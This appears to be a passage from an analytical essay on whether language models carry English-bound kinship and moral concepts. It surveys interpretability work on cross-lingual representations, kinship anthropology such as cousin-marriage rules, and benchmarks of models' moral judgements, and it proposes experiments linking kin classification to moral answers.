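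The most recent evidence separates the choice of language from the meaning of the text. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translated well in one direction (such as Hindi to English) but badly in another (such as Kashmiri to English). They copied the model's state at the end of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied the state from a prompt about a different sentence.

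In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, copying a state at layer 16 from a prompt asking for English could switch the output to English, even if the state came from a different sentence. The matching sentence clearly worked better only from layer 17 onward. Similarly, in a reading test with four options, copying the state from the same question in another language left accuracy at 22% at layer 16 but raised it to 71% at layer 17. A state from a different question never did much better than chance. In all three models, copying a state could change the output language at an earlier layer than it could transfer the content.

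| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Meaning | Choice between similar languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default. Since an internal state taken from any sentence could supply it, the signal seems to encode English as the output language rather than an English concept. This default might make a model write "uncle" where it should write *chacha*, but it would not by itself make the model treat the two kinds of uncle as one concept.

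### When languages draw different boundaries

English, French and Chinese all have words for "small" and "flower", so finding that a model shares these concepts across languages is little evidence about whether its concepts are culture-bound. A feature that was active for *uncle* and for the Hindi words *chacha* (father's brother) and *mama* (mother's brother) would also count as shared across languages, but it would have the boundaries of the English category. A shared concept can therefore still be culture-bound, and testing for this requires words that don't match up across languages.

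Jung and colleagues studied such words in models trained only on Korean and English. They placed emotion adjectives in the sentence "I am X" and its Korean equivalent, and recorded the numbers the model used to represent each adjective. They then measured how close each word was to its nearest neighbour in the other language. Words with no one-word equivalent had weaker matches in 94% of the 4,000 configurations they tried from Korean to English, and in 97% from English to Korean.

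Classifiers based on these distances scored an AUC of 0.81 for Korean words and 0.76 for English ones. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen gap word above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The classifiers identified 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but they also wrongly flagged a fair number of ordinary words.

This is some evidence against the idea that models represent a Korean word the same way as the closest English word. But the samples of gap words are small, and rarer words might also have weaker matches. The configurations used only the first layer, the last few layers or an embedding of the whole sentence. None isolated the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing, so a distinction could be clear in the first and last layers but weak in between.

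Jung and colleagues chose emotions partly because they think researchers disagree about how to arrange emotion concepts in a hierarchy, whereas kin terms are straightforward to arrange. As an example, they place "paternal aunt" and "maternal aunt" under "aunt". That hierarchy suits English, but Iroquois speakers class the mother's sister with the mother. Kin terms would therefore be a harder test of the method than this example suggests.

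Research on cultural knowledge suggests that a model may also register a distinction internally but fail to express it. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) tested 18 models on 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in ten cultures. A probe that used a model's internal representation of a figure's name identified the figure's culture 79% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance and 60% from spelling alone. The models picked the right figure from ten options 67% of the time, but produced the name unaided only 26% of the time.

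Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultures well and fail at the output stage. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the probe was given the name and only had to identify its culture, while the model had to recall the name from a description. People also recognise more names than they can recall. Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *Entangled in Representations* that Western dominance and the flattening of cultural differences are already present in the internal representations. The same model could have both biased representations and problems at the output stage.

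### What a test of kin terms would measure

No published study appears to probe for kin terms inside a large language model. The experiment that swapped the internal records of Beth and Eve showed that a model can store a family's structure, but didn't test which relatives the model groups together.

The closest study of kin terms themselves, *Le sens de la famille* (Tanguy, Fabre and colleagues, 2024), examined 25 French terms in five collections of text. It used word2vec, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. Differences in sex, generation, sibling links and marriage explained 35% of the variation in similarity between the terms when the collections were combined, compared with 11% for web pages and 38% for the newspaper *Le Monde*. Sex mattered most in Wikipedia and marriage in *Le Monde*, so the kind of text affects which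 distinctions stand out. But French *oncle* covers the same four kin types as English *uncle*, so these results can't show whether a model distinguishes relatives whom English groups together.

Hindi would allow that test. Researchers could give a model pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use *chacha* or *mama*, and measure how far apart the model's representations of the two words are at each layer. The first layers will differ because the words are spelled differently, so the middle layers matter most. *Kaka*, a regional synonym for *chacha*, could provide a baseline. If *mama* is as close to *chacha* as *kaka* is at some layer, the model has probably lost the distinction there.

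Any remaining distance between *chacha* and *mama* could come from other associations, for example if *mama* appears more often in children's stories. Researchers could check this by training a probe to tell the father's side from the mother's using words for grandparents and aunts, then testing it on words for uncles. The probe couldn't succeed by memorising *chacha* and *mama*, because it would never have seen them in training.

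An intervention would show whether the model uses the distinction. Suppose a Hindi prompt says that Ravi is the speaker's *chacha* and asks what the speaker calls Ravi's father. The answer is *dada* (father's father), but it would be *nana* (mother's father) if Ravi were the speaker's *mama*. If the middle-layer state for *mama* records the side of the family, copying it into the *chacha* prompt should change the answer from *dada* to *nana*.

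The results would help explain why models write the wrong Hindi word for a grandmother. If the middle layers kept *dadi* and *nani* apart while the model wrote the wrong one, the error would come from word choice. If they merged the two, the model's concept would be too coarse. Researchers could run the test on the same models in which Pardasani and Singh found these mistakes.

Hindi terms for uncles test only whether a model can split an English category. To test categories that cut across English ones, researchers could state the Omaha rule in a prompt, ask for the term for a mother's brother's son, and apply the logit lens. "Cousin" might appear in the middle layers before the model answers "uncle", but it could be a passing association. To find out whether the model relies on the English category, researchers would have to suppress the features for "cousin" and repeat the questions about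 the mother's brother's son and his children. If the answers improved, the English concept had been interfering. If they stayed the same, it probably played little part.

### Where defaults arise in training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. The result is called a base model. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. A default could come from either stage.

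Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight widely used models 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life, and told them to choose which place to describe. The models answered in 24 languages and mostly chose countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States, and one chose Japan and the United States equally often. This counts against the claim that models always default to Anglo-European culture.

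Fernandez de Landa and colleagues looked for the source by comparing base models with their post-trained versions, in English only. The OLMo models also have a version from the intermediate stage. The scores below measure how evenly a model spread its answers over countries, where 1 is perfectly even.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
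| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, after which the models concentrated on the United States and Japan. After post-training, seven of the eight other models compared were also less even, and the eighth, Gemma 2 9B, had barely changed. Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven pairs of models in *It's the humans, not the data* and likewise attribute geopolitical bias to post-training.

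Fine-tuning may have amplified these preferences rather than created them. The United States was already prominent in the base models' answers, and a model trained to give more predictable answers will give its most likely ones more often. Qian and Scherrer found the early English signal in base models, so that signal must come from pretraining. A model's preference for a language and its preference for a country as an example may therefore have different origins.

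No one seems to have traced how a model's default about who counts as an uncle develops during training. Researchers could do this fairly easily with the OLMo models. They could give the version from each training stage an unfinished sentence about what an Omaha speaker calls a mother's brother's son, and compare the probabilities of "cousin" and "uncle". If the base model already favoured "cousin" as strongly as the final one, the default would come from the pretraining text. If the preference grew sharply after supervised fine-tuning, the example answers used in that stage would be the first place to look for the cause.

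## Whether a result about kin terms extends to moral concepts

Even if researchers found that a model's concept of an uncle was thoroughly English and traced it to the pretraining text, the result would extend to the model's social and moral concepts only if kinship is representative of them. Kinship bears directly on some moral rules, because people state those rules in kin categories.

### Four cousins and one marriage rule

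Four of Anton's first cousins are women, the daughters of Frank, Marta, Martin and Flora. English speakers call each of them a cousin, and there is no biological reason to distinguish them, since first cousins of every kind share about an eighth of their genes on average. Yet in many societies with Iroquois-type terms, Anton may marry two of them, but marrying either of the others would be incest.

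Speakers of Sesotho, a language of South Africa and Lesotho, traditionally follow such a rule. Anton's parallel cousins would count as his brothers and sisters, while his cross-cousins would be welcome spouses. Speakers can state the rule without tracing a genealogical path: a person may marry a relative only if the person's own parents call that relative *motjhana*. The word covers, among others, the children of a sibling of the opposite sex. Felix calls Flora's daughter *motjhana*, and Maria uses the same word for Martin's daughter. But Felix calls Frank's daughter his own daughter, and Maria calls Marta's daughter her own, so Anton may not marry either of them.

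The word "cousin" can't express this rule because it doesn't distinguish the two kinds of cousin whom it would be incestuous to marry from the two who are desirable spouses.

Other communities have treated the same four women differently. Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues note in *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019) that Islam adopted inheritance customs that encouraged a woman to marry her father's brother's son. The medieval Western Church, later the Roman Catholic Church, eventually extended its ban on marriage between relatives to sixth cousins.

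| Possible bride | Traditional Sesotho rule | Preference for a father's brother's child | Medieval Western Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's daughter (FBD) | forbidden, as a sister | preferred | forbidden |
| Marta's daughter (MZD) | forbidden, as a sister | no special preference | forbidden |
| Martin's daughter (MBD) | allowed | no special preference | forbidden |
| Flora's daughter (FZD) | allowed | no special preference | forbidden |

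Suppose a model has learned that Sesotho speakers approve of cousin marriage, which is true but incomplete, and classifies Frank's daughter as a "cousin". It will recommend a marriage that her family regards as incestuous. The mistake comes entirely from how the model classifies her, not from how it treats incest, and a kinship test would have detected it.

A model could also avoid the mistake by memorising which of the four paths are allowed. There are sixteen paths for female second cousins, so questions about them would better test whether the model has the Sesotho category.

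A model could also work out whom Anton may marry from clans instead of kin terms. *Emergence of kinship structures and descent systems* describes how many Indigenous societies prohibit marriage within a clan, and how some also specify which clan a person must marry into. If Anton's people have two patrilineal clans and always marry into the other one, Frank's daughter belongs to Anton's clan through her father. So does Marta's daughter, because Marta, like Maria, had to marry a man from that clan. Martin's and Flora's daughters belong to the other clan. The clan rule therefore allows Anton the same two brides as the kin terms do, and a model could apply it perfectly while classing all four women as cousins.

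The two rules can give different answers when there is a third clan. If Marta's husband belongs to it, the clan rule alone would let Anton marry Marta's daughter, whom he calls "sister". A test of marriage rules needs cases like this one, where only the kin term gives the right answer.

### What an uncle owes

In the encyclopedia article *Kinship*, by Eggan, Goody and Pitt-Rivers, Fred Eggan treats kin terms and the behaviour people expect of relatives as parts of one system. Among the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), for example, a woman's eldest brother was traditionally a more important mentor to her children than their father was, because the father belonged to a different clan. If Anton were Haudenosaunee and grew up without guidance, and Martin were Maria's eldest brother, people might well blame Martin and would have less reason to blame Frank. An English speaker who knew only that Anton's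 "uncle" had neglected him couldn't tell which man was at fault.

Frank's position is less clear. Suppose Felix dies and Frank declines to take Anton in. People who call Frank "father" may think he is abandoning his son, while English speakers see an uncle turning down a large favour. But the term doesn't guarantee this reaction. The Haudenosaunee called a father's brother "father" and still looked to the mother's brother for guidance, so even a birth father didn't have all the duties English speakers might expect. A model could correctly call Frank a father and still get his duties wrong by inferring them from the English idea of fatherhood.

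Once we know a community's marriage rule, a kin term can be enough to determine whether a marriage is morally allowed. The term is much less informative about duties, because we still need to know what a father or a mother's brother in that community is supposed to do.

### Kroeber and Rivers

Anthropologists debated early on how much kin terms reveal about social life. In *Kinship and Social Organisation*, a set of lectures from 1913, the British anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers argued that social conditions had "rigorously determined" the terms. His best case was cross-cousin marriage. If men regularly marry the daughters of their mothers' brothers, a man's maternal uncle is also his father-in-law, and it makes sense to use one word for both, as Tamil speakers do.

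Rivers was answering the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who had argued in *Classificatory systems of relationship* (1909) that kin terms reflect language and ways of thinking more than institutions. Kroeber thought that a society may keep a term long after the custom it seems to reflect has gone, or may never have had that custom. He held that institutions could be inferred from terms only with great caution.

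Later evidence supports this caution. Passmore and Jordan found only patchy evidence for theories that link kin terms to marriage, descent and residence. Duties are harder to record than any of these, and their link to kin terms may well be even weaker.

People who use the same kin terms can follow different rules. California allows first cousins to marry and Texas does not, although people in both states use the word "cousin" for the same relatives. Knowing how Texans classify kin would not help anyone predict whether Texas allows cousins to marry.

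Rivers and Kroeber disagreed about why people have the kin terms they do. Whichever of them was right, a Sesotho speaker who wants to follow the traditional marriage rule has to know who counts as a sister. The premise fails only when someone extends it from rules that mention kin categories to values that merely concern the family.

### Kinship and morality across human societies

Some values about family seem to be shared across cultures. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographies of 60 societies for moral comments on seven kinds of cooperation, including helping kin. They read 3,460 paragraphs and extracted 962 observations. In 961 of these, people regarded the cooperative behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not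 intimidated.

The result is less decisive than 961 out of 962 suggests. A coder could record moral approval just because an ethnographer mentioned "family loyalty", so some of the approval may come from the ethnographer's choice of words. Before the coders discussed their differences, their agreement on helping kin was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study also found evidence on an average of only 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society, so it doesn't show that every society values all seven.

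*Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* raises the further objection that the theory behind the study neglects disgust, which other psychologists consider a separate source of moral reactions. This matters for kinship because incest is a standard example of something people find disgusting. Curry and colleagues' theory does predict that people will approve of avoiding inbreeding, but none of the examples of family cooperation in their codebook concerns incest. Their result therefore supports a shared value of helping relatives but does not cover marriage rules.

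Even a universal duty to help kin leaves open who counts as kin and how much a person should give up for them. A test like KinshipQA examines the first question. On the second, Curry and colleagues came across nine passages in which helping one's family conflicted with helping one's group. The passages presented both as good, and the ethnographic record showed no common ranking of the two.

Enke (2017), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, examined how that ranking varies. The study scores societies on the tightness of their kinship, using six features from the *Ethnographic Atlas*:

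- extended rather than nuclear families
- whether couples set up home away from both families (this lowers the score)
- cousin marriage
- polygamy
- lineages
- clans that live in one place

People whose ancestors had tight kinship tend to trust their neighbours more and strangers less. They also put more weight on loyalty to their own group relative to individual rights, harm and justice. In countries with tighter ancestral kinship, firms fill more management jobs through family ties, and people search Google more often for "shame" relative to "guilt". Enke also found the difference in moral values among migrants living in the same country, so their current laws and institutions can't fully explain it. Enke acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

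Schulz and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a similar index. They compared measures of kinship with individualism, conformity and fairness to strangers across countries. Of 34 correlations, 33 went in the direction they predicted and 29 were statistically significant. They also proposed that the medieval Church's marriage bans caused the Western pattern by breaking up Europe's clans and so changing how people there think. They concede that no natural experiment in history is decisive enough to prove this.

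The main criticism is of the claim that the Western Church loosened kinship. In *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, Passmore and Watts reproduced the finding that each century under the Church is associated with kinship that is 0.23 standard deviations looser today. When they used a language tree to account for common ancestry, the association shrank to 0.06. They also point out that the measure of exposure counts only years in which rulers enforced the Church's marriage policies. Rulers may have been more willing to enforce them where kinship was already loose, in which case the causation would run the other way. This criticism leaves open whether tight kinship affects moral values, though common ancestry complicates that comparison too.

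The kinship indices of Enke and of Schulz and colleagues don't include kin terms. Both studies connect moral values to marriage, residence and descent, which are only loosely tied to kin terms. A society could score high on kinship tightness whether it used Hawaiian, Omaha or Sudanese terms. So the human evidence gives little reason to expect that people who class a father's brother as a father also share a particular view of loyalty or justice, and there is no obvious reason to expect this of models either.

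### How models judge family loyalty

Most research on models' moral judgements doesn't refer to kin terms. Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, summarises work covering more than a hundred countries in which models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European societies. The models overestimated how much Western populations care about moral issues and underestimated how much others do. Haslett and colleagues, whom Powdthavee cites, found that frontier models gave answers closer to Western than to Chinese opinion even when asked in Mandarin. Chinese-made models did too, and telling a model to answer as a Chinese person made little difference.

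Powdthavee makes the fair complaint that most of this research measures models' stereotypes of nations more than their own judgements, because it asks them what the average person in some country believes. Comparing a model's answers across languages avoids this problem. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that the judgements of GPT-4 and two other early models varied considerably with the language of the question. But the models also reasoned worse in Hindi and Swahili, so weak language skills may account for some of the variation.

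*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) is the most direct test of family loyalty. It gave six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scenarios in which someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a close relative. It asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people do report it, and whether the model itself would.

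On average, the models judged reporting to be right, and chose it themselves, more than 90% of the time. They predicted that people would report only about half the time, and less often the closer the culprit was to them. So the models had evidently learned that loyalty affects what people do, but they gave it little weight in their own decisions.

The paper suggests that such a policy is culturally selective. That may be true, but a gap between what is right and what people do isn't enough to show it, because many people think they ought to report a brother and then don't. A community in which people consider silence *right* would be clearer evidence. The *Analects* has a famous example, in which a governor praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people, fathers and sons cover for each other, and that this is what uprightness means.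 The experiment had no comparable reference group, since its prompts were all in English and named no population.

Its check against human opinion is also weak, because it compares four annotators' judgements of whether the culprit *should* be reported in 80 of the scenarios with the models' predictions of what people *do*. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) does compare models with people. People's judgements shifted a lot when, for example, someone broke a law for a parent instead of a stranger, while many models' judgements shifted less or inconsistently. Some stronger models did favour relatives where there was a clear duty of care, as in a decision about a sibling's rehabilitation.

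All the relatives in the crime-reporting scenarios are parents, siblings or children, so the experiment doesn't test whether a father's brother gets the loyalty due to a father or only the loyalty due to an uncle. This makes the results hard to connect with kin classification.

Powdthavee gave six models moral dilemmas in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali, and had them rate each action from 1 to 5. Some dilemmas set kinship against merit, such as whether to give a job to a relative. When the prompts left the state of the country's institutions ambiguous, the average ratings for two of these nepotism scenarios hardly differed between languages. Their standard deviations were 0.040 and 0.047, the lowest in that condition; the highest was 0.341.

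Powdthavee takes this as a sign that nepotism triggers moral intuitions that are stable across cultures. The models might equally have learned to judge nepotism mostly from English text and apply the same standard in every language. Enke found that hiring through family ties varies with kinship, so agreement between Danish and Bengali speakers would be a little surprising, although people may disapprove of a practice they take part in. Only ratings from Danish and Bengali speakers themselves could show which reading is right. The averages also pool six models, so opposite differences between languages in two of them could cancel out.

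**Family life in Bangladesh.** *BengaliMoralBench* (Ridoy, Wasi and Tonmoy, 2025) contains 3,000 single-sentence statements about everyday conduct, half ethical and half unethical, written by 30 native Bengali speakers. The family topics include dowry, dividing an inheritance and supporting elders. Models have to label each statement as the annotators did. In the later version (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 94% and 96%.

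Those are high scores for a test of non-Western morality, but the format makes the test fairly easy. Each statement has one right label, and the annotators removed items they couldn't agree on, which would tend to exclude cases where family duty conflicts with something else. They also describe the family items as more globally shared than those about religion or daily activities. Even so, a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, did somewhat worse on the family items, scoring 79.2% on those about justice, against 86.0% on justice statements in general.

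One of the printed errors suggests that not every mistake reflects a Western default. In it, someone says at the start of a marriage discussion that dowry is "not even a question". The annotators labelled this ethical and the model did not. A model with conventional Western values should have approved of refusing a dowry, so this model more likely misread the sentence.

### Testing both in the same models

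No published study appears to have measured both how models classify kin and how the same models make moral judgements that depend on the classification. The closest is the Bangla benchmark by Sijan and colleagues, who gave twelve models kinship puzzles and 392 questions about social customs such as hospitality, refusals and criticism. By their table, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.7, but this may simply reflect that stronger models do better on most tests, whatever the subject. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost the same score on customs, 86.15% and 86.41%, while their kinship scores were nearly 25 points apart. Customs are also more a matter of etiquette than of morality.

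Two of the twelve models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, were also tested on BengaliMoralBench. Each got about half of the kinship puzzles right, but on the moral statements GPT-4o-mini scored about 95% and Llama about 80%. Two models are far too few for a general conclusion, but a model can evidently get about half of the Bangla kinship puzzles wrong and still match Bangladeshi annotators' judgments on most everyday moral statements.

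A joint test would have to use moral questions whose answers depend on a kin category. The researchers could describe 100 families like Anton's and state that the community uses Iroquois-type kin terms and forbids marriage between brother and sister. They could then ask, in separate conversations, what Anton calls Frank's daughter and whether it would be acceptable there for him to marry her.

Suppose a model calls her "cousin" in 40 of the families and accepts the marriage in 36 of them, but accepts it in only 6 of the 60 where it calls her "sister". The two errors tend to occur in the same families, though a hard-to-read family description could cause both. The researchers could then ask about each marriage again, stating that Anton calls her "sister". If the model now accepts about 10 of the 100 marriages instead of 42, the English category was causing the moral error. If it still accepts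 about 42, the kinship test was a poor guide to its moral judgement even in this case, where the two should be most closely connected.

To test judgments about duty, the prompt has to state who owes what, as well as who is called what. Suppose Anton's father, Felix, has died, and Anton's school fees are affordable for both Frank, his father's brother, and Martin, his mother's brother. In one version, the community expects any man called "father" to pay, which includes Frank. In another, it expects the mother's brother to pay. The model has to decide who has failed Anton if nobody pays. Because the prompt states the norm, a wrong answer can't come from ignorance of local duties. A model that blames "his uncles" equally is still using the English category.

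The dilemma about reporting a crime would show whether the category also affects loyalty. The culprit could be Felix, Frank or Martin, in a family with English-type terms and in one with Iroquois-type terms. It would be best to ask the models what people in that community would do, because their own answers favour reporting nearly 100% of the time, which leaves little room for a difference. With English-type terms, the predictions for Frank and Martin should be about equal. With Iroquois-type terms, the prediction for Frank should move towards the one for Felix, provided that people in such communities treat the two men alike, which only people who live in one could confirm.

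The questions should also separate understanding a norm from agreeing with it. A model may recognize that Frank's community expects him to pay and still judge the expectation unfair. Many Bangladeshis likewise understand dowry but consider it unfair. A model's concept is culture-bound only if it misrepresents what the community requires or whom the requirement covers.

Moral concepts that don't involve relatives, such as honesty or the fair division of a prize, would need a separate comparison. Researchers could check whether the models that most often default to "cousin" also give the answers about honesty that are closest to Western opinion, after controlling for general ability. With twelve models, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, and models from the same company aren't independent cases. For a cleaner test, researchers could train versions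 of one small model on text with different shares of English and see whether their kin categories and answers about honesty shift together.
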